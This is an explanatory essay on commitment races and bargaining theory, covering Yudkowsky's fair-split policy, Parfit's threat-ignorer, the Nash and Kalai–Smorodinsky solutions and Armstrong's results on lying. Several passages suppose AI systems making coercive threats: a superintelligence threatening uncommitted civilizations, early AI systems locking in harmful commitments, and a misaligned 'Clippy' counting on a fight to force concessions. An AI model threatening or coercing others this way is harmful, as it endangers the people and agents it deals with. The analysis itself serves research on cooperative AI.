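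Yudkowsky also gave a more general reason to distrust the logic of the race. He developed timeless decision theory, an early logical decision theory, because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommends the same doubt about the argument that whoever commits "logically first" gets $9. The doubt should be greater if the winner is the agent with less computing power, which commits sooner because it thinks less. This is a reason to look for a better theory, but it doesn't show that one exists.

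### Refusing to look

Another commenter under Kokotajlo's post proposed a different defence, refusing to learn of the other side's commitment. A commitment achieves nothing unless the other side learns of it. In Chicken, a driver can put on a blindfold, and the opponent then gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel because the blindfolded driver won't see it. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. The commenter also suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps when the other car swerves, so that a blindfolded driver can respond to what the other car does without having to respond to a missing steering wheel.

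Kokotajlo answered that refusing to look is a kind of commitment. A driver who wears a blindfold commits to acting on prior beliefs, in the hope that the opponent will see the blindfold and adapt. Kokotajlo also thought that a driver with a scanner would lose to one with only a blindfold. The commenter disputed this, because a blindfolded driver can still swerve, and going without the scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it.

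Kokotajlo seems right that the blindfold doesn't end the race. If each driver can see whether the other is blindfolded, both have a reason to put theirs on first, much as Schelling's bargainer could gain from being known to receive no mail. The commenter's point about communication holds where the other side can't see the commitment at all, as in Chlaß and Miettinen's baseline game.

A fair-split responder doesn't need a blindfold, because learning about the proposer's commitment doesn't change its answer. But a proposer that refuses to look at the responder's policy can't base its demand on it. A greedy proposer can avoid being deterred this way, just as a driver can avoid being pressured to swerve by not seeing the other driver throw away the steering wheel.

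*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, applies a similar idea to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It suggests that before a civilization simulates a powerful AI that might threaten it, the civilization should irrevocably commit to retaliating against threats. The AI would then see that it had nothing to gain by threatening that civilization, and would threaten only uncommitted ones. The post concedes that this doesn't yet deal with commitment races, since the AI could commit before looking at the civilization.

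### Parfit's threat-ignorer

The philosopher Derek Parfit had examined the same problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he distinguishes threats from warnings. Saying that I will do something unless you comply is a warning if doing it would be worse only for you, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. By this definition, "give me $5 or I refuse" is a threat.

Parfit then imagines people who are transparent, meaning that they can't deceive one another, and who never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. Each of them would benefit from becoming a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always carries out threats, even when doing so makes them worse off. Everyone would believe a threat-fulfiller's threats, so if one refused to cooperate without the largest share of the gains, the others would give in. Parfit's answer is to become a "threat-ignorer", someone who always ignores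 threats, even when doing so makes them worse off. A threat-fulfiller who can see this disposition has no reason to threaten them.

When a committed proposer insists on $9, a fair-split responder ignores that threat and, by refusing the offer, fulfils a threat of its own. Parfit allows that someone might make only defensive threats, but he thinks they would be tempted to use the same disposition for gain.

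In the case "My Slavery", two people live on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that can destroy the island. The bomb explodes unless its owner regularly dials a secret number, so killing the owner wouldn't help. The owner forces the other person to work by threatening to set it off, and only has to leave the slave a life worth living. The slave escapes by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer, which includes coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. The slave takes only a small risk in doing this, because making a new threat would now be clearly worse for the owner.

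Then, by bad luck, the owner momentarily forgets the change and demands a coconut, threatening to blow them both up. The slave refuses despite knowing that the threat is sincere, and both die.

Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to refuse the coconut. The slave acted on a belief that was rational to adopt but false. Parfit rejects the principle that if it is rational to make yourself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational. You might have excellent reasons to make yourself believe that the Earth is flat, but it would still be round. Similarly, a responder may gain by becoming disposed to turn down $4, but that doesn't make it rational to turn down the $4 once the offer is made.

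The deaths occur partly because the slave refuses every time. Suppose the owner values the coconut at 1 and dying at −1,000, and gets 0 by making no threat. By the general condition on refusal payoffs, the slave could hand over the coconut 999 times in 1,000 and the threat would still not be worth making. This policy is much safer, but it doesn't answer Parfit's objection, because on the rare occasion when chance calls for a refusal, the slave must still choose to die over a coconut.

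### Are policies or single acts rational?

David Gauthier, a philosopher who tried to ground morality in self-interest, disagreed. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that if a disposition is the best one for an agent to have, then the choices that express it are rational too, even when another choice would benefit the agent more at the time. His main example was keeping agreements. "Constrained maximizers" keep agreements with people who are disposed to do the same. Others can often recognize this disposition, so constrained maximizers can make deals that are closed to people who cheat whenever it benefits them. Gauthier had already argued that, in nuclear deterrence, if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to carry it out when deterrence fails.

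He later changed his view on threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent can expect to do at least as well as if it had never made the plan. Keeping a promise often passes this test because the promise brought some benefit in return, but carrying out a failed threat doesn't, because the agent would have done better never to have made the threat.

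Whether the policy passes this test for the $4 offer depends on what the proposer would have offered a responder who yields. Suppose the proposer would have offered a yielding responder $1 but offers this one $4, having seen its policy and made an honest mistake about what is fair. Before the roll, the responder expects $3.33 from following its policy, which is more than the $1 it would have got by yielding, so the policy passes. If the proposer would have offered $4 to anyone, a yielding responder would have got the full $4, so the policy fails. Even in the first case, the test supports the refusal only if the responder applies it before the roll, because once the roll has come up "refuse", following the policy brings nothing, which is less than $1.

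Some of this dispute is about words. Parfit and the earlier Gauthier can agree on which disposition to acquire and on what the responder loses by refusing, but disagree about whether to call the refusal rational. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes dropping the claim that policy-based reasoning competes with causal and evidential decision theory. It calls such reasoning "commitment theory", describes it as something like cooperation with one's past self, and keeps the same practical recommendations. Others see a substantive error. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee of a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on a theory in the logical family says he thinks their account is wrong.

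Whether refusing is called rational does matter to an agent that can't bind itself. If such an agent comes to agree with Parfit that refusing $4 is irrational, it will probably take the $4, and a proposer who can predict this will offer less. Parfit's slave avoids the problem by changing his beliefs about rationality before the threat arrives. A program that can rewrite itself could do something similar, so it could get the benefits of the policy without accepting Gauthier's view. An agent without that power has to find the refusal reasonable when it costs $4, and Parfit's argument gives it no reason to.

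### Does the reasoning generalise?

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with all of Yudkowsky's argument. His post had limited commitment races to consequentialists in his narrow sense, and an agent that refuses unfair offers as a matter of policy isn't a consequentialist in that sense. He expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle these situations well.

He still worries about the AI systems that people will actually build. Asked what rationality is, most experts would offer causal decision theory, evidential decision theory, or the best replies of standard game theory, all of which he considers consequentialist in his sense. Developers might deliberately build in such a theory, or a system might absorb it early on from its surroundings. A system might also learn to reason this way because it works well when no other agents are involved. By the time the system could change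 its own reasoning, it might already have made harmful commitments.

The researcher DiGiovanni adds that people could make bad decisions about commitments and lock them into early systems. He thinks it is complacent to assume that those systems will handle the problem better than human specialists. For example, he warns against training a system to follow a fair-split policy with no other safeguards.

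Another commenter in the thread, apparently Wei Dai (he refers to the original description of updateless decision theory as his own), doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a decision theory, even informally. He found it just as plausible that the best available strategy is to try to win the race by being as clever as possible, or to mix racing and cooperating in some messy way.

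Yudkowsky accepted part of this, agreeing that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to solve. He wrote that he had been describing properties a solution should have, and had not derived one from first principles.

A general theory would have to solve many problems that don't arise in the Ultimatum Game. The game has one sum of money, two players and an obvious candidate for a fair split, and the responder can see exactly what the proposer is demanding, so a one-line formula can give the chance of acceptance. In most real encounters, an agent would first have to work out what counts as a demand, what the other side would get without a deal, and whether anyone chose the demand with the agent's reaction in mind.

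Kokotajlo suggested that, without a complete theory, an agent could maximize expected value as usual but reject any plan that a trained classifier flags as exploitation. A clever opponent could then search for demands that exploit the agent but that the classifier misses. He thought this might be manageable, because the classifier could also treat signs of such a search as exploitation. But an opponent that can secretly simulate the agent could still search without being noticed.

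## What is the fair split, and what happens when the parties disagree about it?

A responder using a fair-split policy needs to know the demander's fair share, which the acceptance formula doesn't provide. Arbital suggests using the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what it adds to the group.

With two players, imagine that they arrive one after the other and each collects whatever its arrival adds. The player who arrives first adds only what it could get alone, and the other adds the rest. Averaged over the two possible orders, each player gets its separate payoff plus half the joint gain, which is the amount by which the two do better together than apart. If the players could get *a* and *b* separately and *V* together, the player with *a* should end up with

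*a* + (*V* − *a* − *b*)/2.

In the Ultimatum Game, neither player can get anything alone, so each should get half of the $10. In the used-car sale, the owner starts with a car worth $5,000 to them and should get half of the $3,000 joint gain, so the rule again gives a price of $6,500.

The rule is harder to apply when one side does more of the work. In the lesson from *planecrash*, the children later have to solve a two-person puzzle before they divide the 12 jellychips, and the puzzle is sometimes much harder for one of them. Suppose the child with the harder part thinks 4 jellychips would make up for its extra work. That leaves a net gain of 8 to split evenly, so this child should get 8 of the 12 jellychips and the other child 4. If the other child thinks the extra work is worth only 2 jellychips, it calculates a split of 7 and 5. Both children are dividing the net gain evenly, but the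 second child asks for 5 jellychips when the first thinks 4 is fair. Under graduated refusal, the first child turns that request down slightly more than one time in five.

Bargaining theorists usually require that a solution not depend on which player we call player 1. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats that sort of requirement as plausible, but adds that the relative size of the players' contributions seems to matter for fairness.

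Outside options cause similar disagreements. Suppose a dealer in the next town will pay the car's owner $6,000. If we count this as what the owner can get without the buyer, the joint gain shrinks to $2,000 and the fair price rises to $7,000. The buyer might reply that the dealer is irrelevant, because the owner would never take $6,000 over the original fair price of $6,500. I'm not sure which of them is right, and both could be arguing in good faith.

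This $500 disagreement prevents the sale more than half the time. If the buyer refuses, the owner still gets $6,000 from the dealer, so by the formula for refusal payoffs the buyer must accept the $7,000 price with a probability below (6,500 − 6,000)/(7,000 − 6,000), or one half. Without the dealer, the owner would keep a car worth $5,000 to them, and the buyer could accept the same price almost 75% of the time.

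### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

Players can transfer money or jellychips to each other unit for unit, but many bargains don't allow this. Theorists describe those bargains by listing the utilities that each possible agreement would give the players. The scale of each player's utility is arbitrary, so it isn't obvious what an equal split would be. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, where he assumed a "magical" solution that identifies the fair outcome and asked how an agent should use it.

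John Nash proposed one solution in 1950. It picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another in 1975. It picks the best agreement that gives both players the same fraction of the most they could each hope to gain. Changing the units of either player's utility doesn't change which agreement either solution picks.

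Suppose both players get 0 without a deal, and the best agreements are (0, 10), (5, 10), (10, 0) and lotteries between them, with player 1's payoff written first. Player 1 can get up to 5 while player 2 still gets 10. Beyond that, each extra unit for player 1 reduces player 2's payoff by two units.

The Nash solution is (5, 10), where the product of the gains is 50. The product is 48 at (6, 8) and 40 at (4, 10). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the players equal payoffs, because each could hope for at most 10, and the best such agreement gives each about 6.67. Player 1 will prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and player 2 the Nash solution, and each can defend its preference with a respectable principle.

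*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists the principles on which the two solutions differ. The Nash solution stays the same when an agreement it didn't pick becomes unavailable, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can change. If we rule out every agreement that gives player 1 more than 6.67, player 1's highest possible payoff falls, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (6.67, 6.67) to about (5.71, 8.57), even though (6.67, 6.67) is still available.

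On the other hand, better opportunities can make a player worse off under the Nash solution, but never under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose the best agreements are (0, 10), (6.67, 6.67), (10, 0) and lotteries between them. Both solutions pick (6.67, 6.67). If (5, 10) then becomes available, the Nash solution moves there and player 1 loses 1.67, although every earlier agreement is still possible.

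In *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, Steinerberger (2026) rescaled two-player bargains so that each player's best payoff is 1 and proved that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are never farther apart than in this example. Howard Raiffa's compromise, which divides the gain in tiny steps according to what each player can still hope for, gives roughly (6, 8). But in some bargains, maximizing the sum of the rescaled payoffs gives one player almost everything, while the other solutions give each about half.

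Sharing more information may not settle the players' disagreement about what is fair. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that even when both players can see all the payoffs, one may consider the Nash solution fair and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

### What honest disagreement costs

Suppose player 1 demands 6.67, its payoff under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but player 2 thinks the Nash solution is fair, which would give player 1 only 5. Under hard refusal, both get zero. Under graduated refusal, player 2 accepts with a probability just under 5/6.67, or 0.75, and each player expects about 5.

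This is almost as good for player 1 as the Nash solution. Player 2 gets half of what it thinks is fair, and less than the 6.67 it could have got by giving in. If player 2 makes the demand instead, asking for 10 when player 1 thinks 6.67 is fair, player 1 accepts about two thirds of the time. Player 2's expected payoff is then about 6.67, and player 1's is 3.33. So the result depends on who makes the demand as well as on what each side thinks is fair.

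In the $10 game, few deals fail when the proposer and responder disagree by only a few cents about what is fair. If the proposer demands $5.01 and the responder thinks $5 is fair, about 0.2% of deals fail. That rises to 17% at $6 and 29% at $7. In general, the share of deals lost is the disputed amount divided by the proposer's demand.

These figures assume that only the responder randomizes. A proposer who honestly thinks the fair split is $6 for itself and $4 for the responder may also object to the responder holding out for $5. Suppose the proposer offers $5 with 40% probability and $4 otherwise, and the responder accepts the $4 offer five times in six. Then the proposer averages $5 and the responder $4. (Both would lower these probabilities slightly to make overclaiming strictly worse.) One deal in ten fails, instead of one in six.

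### Why some waste is unavoidable

No procedure can avoid this waste and also stop both players from profiting by a self-serving standard. Suppose the same two players always divide the full $10. If the proposer gets more than $5, it gains from having a standard more generous to itself than the responder's. If it gets $5 or less, the responder gets at least $5, which is more than the $4 that the proposer thinks is fair. To prevent both kinds of gain, the proposer can get at most $5 and the responder at most $4, so at least $1 goes to waste.

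According to Arbital, Yudkowsky devised his approach in response to a result by the researcher Stuart Armstrong about players who lie about their utilities. Armstrong's *in the pareto world liars prosper* considers procedures that use the players' stated utilities to pick an efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The procedures must also treat the players alike when their stated positions are symmetrical. Armstrong proved that every such procedure rewards lying in some case.

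His proof uses two bargains that players can make look identical by lying. In one, the best outcomes are (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95) and (1, 0), so the procedure must pick (0.95, 0.95). Player 2 can lie and claim that this outcome is worth only 0.4 to it. If the procedure then gives any weight to (0, 1), player 2 really gets more than 0.95 and so gains by lying. To avoid rewarding the lie, the procedure must pick the outcome now listed as (0.95, 0.4), or a lottery between that and (1, 0).

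In the other bargain, honest players get 0.55 each. Player 1 can misstate the value of two inferior options so that the stated utilities match those in the first bargain. The outcome listed as (0.95, 0.4) is really worth 0.6 to player 1. The procedure receives the same figures as before, so it must make the same choice, and player 1 gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55. Whatever the procedure chooses from these figures, a player can therefore gain by lying in at least one of the two bargains.

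This shows only that lying helps in some cases. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that the problem is severe for both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. A liar who knows the other player's preferences can obtain any agreement that both players prefer to no deal, essentially by claiming that every other agreement would be worse for them than no deal. If both players do this, they usually end up with no deal.

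Armstrong's proof applies only to efficient outcomes, so agents can avoid its conclusion by giving up some efficiency. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky proposed that each agent draw up a list of acceptable bargains. The list starts with the outcome the agent thinks is fair, and each later entry is worse for both players. In his example, with the agent's own payoff first, it begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The other agent does the same from its own idea of fairness, and they look for a bargain both accept. If the lists run out first, there is no deal. An agent that adopts a greedier standard has to go further down the other's list, and its own payoff falls with each step.

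The post *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this proposal and applies it to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation gives each player 1. Each player thinks it fair to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each therefore lets the other get at most 0.8, and if its own payoff is below 1.1, it lowers that limit by a tenth of the shortfall. The best outcome that both accept gives each player about 0.77, so each loses nearly a quarter of what full cooperation would have given it, although each asked for only a tenth more than an equal share.

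In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong suggested giving each player the share that the *other* player considers fair for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player would get 0.8. In the dispute between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, player 1 would get 5 and player 2 would get 6.67. This wastes as little as possible while preventing either player from profiting from its own standard. But a player's standard then affects only the other player's payoff, so a player can threaten to adopt a harsher one without losing anything. Yudkowsky's version wastes a little more but makes overclaiming strictly unprofitable.

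Another commenter proposed giving the wasted part to a third agent. If the proposer gets $5 and the responder $4, the third agent collects the remaining $1 and nothing is lost overall. The commenter recognized that one of the players could secretly bribe the third agent to share the money. The proposal also fails if every available agent is already a party to the deal.

### Does it pay to distort your idea of fairness?

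Arbital claims that agents using the policy can't gain by setting their fair share above or below what others think is fair. This is true if everyone else thinks $5 is fair. The policy makes overclaiming unprofitable, and a responder that decides it deserves only $4 will get $4 from any proposer who knows this.

The claim is less secure when honest people disagree about what is fair. Suppose half of responders think the proposer should keep $5, the other half think $6, and the proposer can't tell them apart. Demanding $6 earns just under $5 on average from the first group and always earns $6 from the second, or about $5.50 overall. A proposer who privately believes $5 is fair can therefore gain by claiming that $6 is fair, even though every responder follows the policy correctly.

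The responders with the $5 standard could remove this gain by accepting the $6 demand less than two thirds of the time, instead of five sixths. But they would then refuse more than twice as often, including when the proposer sincerely thinks $6 is fair. The more people's honest opinions about fairness vary, the more it costs to deter others from faking one.

A party can also accept the standard of fairness but lie about the facts. The car's buyer might agree that splitting the gain equally is fair, but claim that the car is worth only $5,100 to them. If the owner believes this, the fair price seems to be $5,050, and the buyer saves $1,450. The owner accepts because the offer looks fair. The policy protects the owner against an unfair split only if the owner knows how large the gain is.

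Armstrong's later post *Lying in negotiations* suggests defences that include finding out what the other side really values and hiding one's own preferences. A reader added that sellers often name a price without asking what the buyer would pay. If the owner insists on $6,500, the buyer's lie achieves nothing. But a buyer who really values the car at $6,000 will walk away, and the two sides lose a possible gain of $1,000.

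An agent might also limit which standards it accepts as honest. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 prefers (1, 11), but no impartial standard would favour it, so player 1 can dismiss a demand for it as self-serving. This test rules out demands that no impartial standard supports, but a player can still choose whichever impartial standard suits it best, as both players could do in the dispute over the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. A player might even bind itself to that standard before the bargaining starts.

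### When the disagreement is wide

The policy wastes little in the $10 game partly because most people have similar ideas of a fair split. A peace treaty or a divorce settlement may cover dozens of matters that the parties value differently, and they may disagree about what would happen without a deal. Their estimates of a fair outcome could then be very far apart. If one side demands nine tenths of the gain because it thinks that is fair, and the other thinks the first side deserves only two tenths, then under graduated refusal the second side accepts the demand less than 2/9 of the time. On average, they lose more than three quarters of the gain, which is not much better than if neither side ever conceded.

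This seems to me the most serious practical objection to the policy. Graduated refusal loses little value only if the parties' ideas of fairness are already fairly close, and the policy can't ensure that they are.

Applying the policy separately to each term of an agreement can make a deal much less likely. Suppose an agreement has ten terms, each worth $10, and on every term the demander wants $6 where the responder thinks $5 is fair. The demander wants $60 in total against a fair share of $50, so the responder can accept the whole package almost 5/6 of the time. If the responder instead rolled a die for each term and walked out after any refusal, the deal would survive only about 16% of the time.

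### Should refusals change your idea of fairness?

If two agents meet repeatedly, they could reduce the waste by adjusting their standards. The children in *planecrash* expect this to happen, with fewer refusals as they converge on a shared idea of what is fair. If they don't adjust, a proposer who demands $6 and a responder who thinks $5 is fair together lose an average of $1.67 a round.

But an agent that changes its standard because others insist on theirs can be exploited. Suppose a responder starts out thinking the proposer should get $5, and after each round moves its estimate halfway towards whatever the proposer demanded. If the proposer keeps demanding $9, the estimate rises to $7, then $8, then $8.50. The proposer's expected payoff rises with it, averaging about $7.13 over the first four rounds. In the comments on the 2013 post, one reader called agents that adopt others' definitions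 of fairness "trivially exploitable". Another replied that not all flexibility is exploitable, since an agent could revise its standard only in its own favour. That is true, but if both agents do this, their standards will move further apart.

Stastny and colleagues tested the trade-off with simple learning agents. In one repeated game, two players each choose between two options. If both choose the first, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, they get nothing. The first option is better by the standard of maximizing the total, and the second by the standard of avoiding inequality. Agents that had trained separately with different standards cooperated much less successfully than agents that had trained together.

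The researchers then gave some agents a set of acceptable standards instead of a single one. When such an agent detected that its partner was following a different standard rather than cheating, it drew a new standard at random from its set. Coordination now failed only when the two agents' sets had nothing in common. But an agent that accepted either standard always ended up following its partner's if the partner accepted only one, so a stubborn partner could exploit the flexibility that prevented breakdowns. These were small games with known payoffs and a hand-written rule for switching, so we can't infer from them how large the problem would be elsewhere.

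A more careful agent could revise its standard only when it learns something relevant, for example that the puzzle really was harder for the other child, and ignore mere persistence. But this information often comes from the other side, which has a reason to exaggerate it. Armstrong noted that, because disagreement wastes money, each player can also offer to shift its idea of fairness towards the middle if the other does the same, but that this makes blackmail possible. If one player thinks the proposer should keep $5 and the other thinks $6, they can settle on $5.50 and waste nothing. But if the proposer expects them to meet halfway, it can claim that $9 is fair and move the midpoint to $7.

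## What if the other side has committed against the policy?

Graduated refusal deters an opponent that best-responds to the responder's policy. But an opponent can instead reason as the responder does and commit to an unfair demand, leaving the responder to adapt.

### Turning the policy around

Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, while the proposer thinks it should get $7 and the responder $3. The responder accepts a $7 demand with a probability just under 5/7. The proposer also uses graduated refusal, and it thinks a responder who holds out for $5 is asking for too much, so it commits to its own policy. It will offer $3 to any responder that always accepts $3. If a responder holds out for $5, the proposer will offer $5 only some of the time, so that holding out earns the responder just under $3 on average.

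When the proposer doesn't offer $5, it offers $3, which this responder accepts about 5/7 of the time. The responder's refusal payoff is therefore about $2.14, and under the formula for refusal payoffs, the proposer can offer $5 with a probability just under (3 − 2.14)/(5 − 2.14), or 0.3. The responder then averages about $3 and the proposer about $5, and about $2 is wasted on average.

Either side could now do very slightly better by adopting the other's standard, since the responder would then be certain of $3, or the proposer of $5. But almost all of the recovered $2 would go to the side that hadn't moved, so each has a reason to wait for the other to move. The formula doesn't determine who should give way, because both are applying it correctly.

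A harsher proposer could refuse to deal with anyone whose standard differs from its own. Both sides would then get nothing unless the responder changed its standard, which a responder that adapts to incentives would do.

In the discussion where Yudkowsky defended the policy, a commenter (apparently the researcher Martín Soto, who makes the same case elsewhere) objected that the policy is attractive only if you expect the other player to best-respond to you. The other player might instead check which notion of fairness you use and punish you according to how far it is from their own. The commenter argued that you should try to shape your opponent's incentives if you think it reasons one step less far than you do, and adapt to it if you think it reasons one step further. He saw no general way to decide between the two.

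Yudkowsky expects sufficiently smart agents to play in a way that gives neither side a reason to out-think the other, provided both have reached some minimum level of sophistication. He denied that superintelligences would play as if each picked a level and the higher level won $9. If an opponent were foolish enough to compete in levels, Yudkowsky would refuse every offer below $9, whatever level the opponent chose.

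The commenter agreed that a superintelligence could adopt such a policy, and that most of them conceivably would, but he asked why this was likely. In his view, the principle that nobody should gain by being more sophisticated is itself a notion of fairness, about bargaining methods rather than shares of the money, and other agents may not hold it. For example, an AI that comes to believe early on that most others are simulating it and adapting to it has a reason to be stubborn.

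The commenter seems right that the principle needs a separate defence. Yudkowsky's answer to the opponent who competes in levels illustrates the problem, because refusing everything below $9 is the greedy policy that a fair-split agent is supposed to avoid. If two agents each mistook the other for that kind of opponent, both would get nothing.

Two agents that each insist on $5 can both get it, so a commitment to an even split works when everybody makes it. A commitment to $7 works only if most others don't make it, because two agents can't both get $7.

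### Can an unfair commitment be rational?

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) accepts that fair demands are generally safer than greedy ones because more agents will agree to them. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but he doesn't think we can be confident that every powerful agent will find a greedy demand too risky.

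His argument depends on the difference between a choice that is best *ex ante*, given what the agent knew when it chose, and one that is best *ex post*, given how things turned out. If two agents each commit to demanding $7 of the $10 and both get nothing, they can see afterwards that an even split would have been better. But neither necessarily chose badly, because each may have had good evidence that the other would give in, like a gambler who loses a bet at favourable odds. So intelligent agents may still end up in conflict, even though conflict is wasteful.

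According to DiGiovanni, the fair-split policy solves the whole problem only if one of two assumptions holds. The first is that nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt the policy. Agents that have to commit before they can communicate would need to reason so similarly that each could treat its own choice as determining what the others choose.

He gives several reasons to doubt this. An agent may face its most important bargains well before it is as capable as it will ever be. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently, notice different evidence or calculate with different shortcuts. And there may be no single best way to bargain, since what works depends on whom you meet. An agent that has dealt mainly with pushovers will have learned different habits from one that has dealt mainly with fair-split agents.

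The second assumption is that the other side will best-respond to the policy. DiGiovanni points out that a fair-split agent deliberately doesn't best-respond when choosing its own policy, because that would make it exploitable. So the agent shouldn't be extremely confident that others haven't reached the same conclusion and committed to a greedier demand.

A reader replied that agents might avoid greedy demands for simpler reasons. They might read the other side's code and see that it will refuse, or learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair splits. DiGiovanni considered both possibilities important, but noted that by the first argument, a fair agent should also accept less when it sees that a greedy one has committed to its demand.

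Updateless agents still face this difficulty. They can avoid careless commitments, such as one made before hearing of some reasonable standard of fairness. But two updateless agents may each decide not to let their demands depend on the other's, because that dependence would weaken their bargaining position. They are then playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves, and each should drive straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve.

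A commenter on Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* described the resulting regress. If your opponent would swerve on seeing you become a robot that always drives straight, you should become one. If your opponent has already become such a robot, you should swerve. But if others can predict that you would swerve, they will become robots for that reason, so you shouldn't be disposed to swerve. Yet if you always drive straight at such robots, you are hardly different from one, and two of them will crash when they meet.

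The same problem can stop agents from agreeing to a safer procedure. Yudkowsky's lists of acceptable bargains, in which each side gradually settles for less without letting the other profit, would prevent a total breakdown if both sides used them. DiGiovanni imagines a well-intentioned AI, "Friendly", bargaining with a misaligned one, "Clippy". Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without such a procedure, and doesn't much mind a fight. It also expects that Friendly will feel safe demanding more once the procedure has ruled out the worst kind of conflict. So Clippy declines to take part.

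Friendly could promise not to demand more than it would have demanded if Clippy had opted out. To verify that promise, Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have done in a situation that never occurred, which may be harder than checking an ordinary commitment. DiGiovanni also thinks Clippy is probably wrong to be so confident that Friendly will back down, but notes that this needs a separate argument.

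### How many opponents have to give in?

None of these writers puts numbers on the argument. The two examples that follow are illustrations with invented proportions, based on the $10 game.

In the first, a responder meets a mixture of proposers. A share *c* of them are fixed demanders that always ask for $7, and the rest are best-responders. If the responder uses graduated refusal, it gets $5 from each best-responder and about $2.14 from each fixed demander, so on average it earns

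5 − 2.86*c*.

If it always yields, best-responders offer it $1 and fixed demanders offer it $3, for an average of

1 + 2*c*.

When half the proposers are fixed demanders, refusal earns about $3.57 and yielding earns $2. Refusal earns more until *c* passes about 82%. A responder can therefore misjudge many of its opponents and still benefit from the policy.

This treats *c* as given. The objection is that agents may choose to become fixed demanders, so the second example looks at that choice. An agent must decide whether to bind itself to a $7 demand or follow the fair-split policy. It will meet fixed $7 demanders, graduated refusers, and yielders, who accept whatever the other side demands. The table gives the agent's average earnings from each.

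| Opponent | Fixed $7 demand earns | Fair-split policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| Yielder | $7 | $5 |
| Fixed $7 demander | $0 | about $2.14 |
| Graduated refuser | just under $5 | $5 |

Let *s* be the share of yielders and *k* the share of fixed demanders. The fixed demand gains $2 from each yielder, loses about $2.14 with each fixed demander, and loses a small penalty *e* with each refuser. It is the better choice when

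2*s* > 2.14*k* + (1 − *s* − *k*) × *e*.

With 10% yielders and 5% fixed demanders, the fixed demand earns about eight cents more per encounter, even after the penalty of just under two cents from Arbital's curve. The refusers can remove this profit by accepting a $7 demand slightly less than 70% of the time, instead of about 71%. With 30% yielders and 10% fixed demanders, they would have to lower that rate to about 62%.

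All the profit from binding yourself to $7 comes from yielders, so without them it is never profitable, however early you do it. The strategy also becomes less profitable as more agents adopt it, because fixed demanders get nothing from each other. With 10% yielders, it stops being profitable once about 9% of the population are fixed demanders. Their share could still grow if yielding spread, which might happen because a yielder gets $3 from a fixed demander, while a refuser gets only $2.14.

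Kokotajlo suggests that few advanced agents would give in, because anyone who understands commitment races can see the danger of being known to do so. He also points out that agents usually pick up some defences against exploitation from evolution, culture or learning before they reason explicitly about strategy. If most of the opponents an agent expects to meet have such defences, bullying will waste its resources and perhaps unite the others against it. He suspects that such considerations favour fairness overall, but isn't confident that they are strong enough to eliminate the problem.

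Dai was less optimistic, because people often give in. He wrote that governments often negotiate with terrorists and that many people obey empty threats, such as the threat of hell. If AI systems learn from people how to respond to threats, or leave such decisions to people, many could give in too. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is fairly rare because governments suppress it. This is a good point about societies with governments, but it is less reassuring in a commitment race, where there may be nobody to enforce the rules.

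### Why early beliefs matter

In the second example, the right choice depends on *s* and *k*, which an agent may have to estimate before it has met anyone. An agent that expects 40% yielders and 10% fixed demanders will calculate that a fixed $7 demand gains it about 58 cents per encounter. An agent that expects 5% yielders and 20% fixed demanders will calculate that the same demand loses it more than 30 cents. Both agents reason correctly from their estimates. If two agents with the first set of estimates meet, they both demand $7 and get nothing.

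Soto argues that no rule can tell an agent, whatever its beliefs, which information should affect its actions. An agent that lets its later actions depend on what it learns about others can adapt when adapting is best, but others may exploit this by arranging for it to learn that they won't budge. If it ignores that information, it may end up in conflict with an opponent that really won't budge. The agent has to decide which information to use from its early beliefs, or prior, and agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

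Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent can safely learn anything, because it responds to what it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that his argument never required agents to avoid learning. An updateless agent can know that its opponent has committed to $7 and still refuse to act on this because ignoring such commitments looked best under its prior, though whether that was wise depends on the prior.

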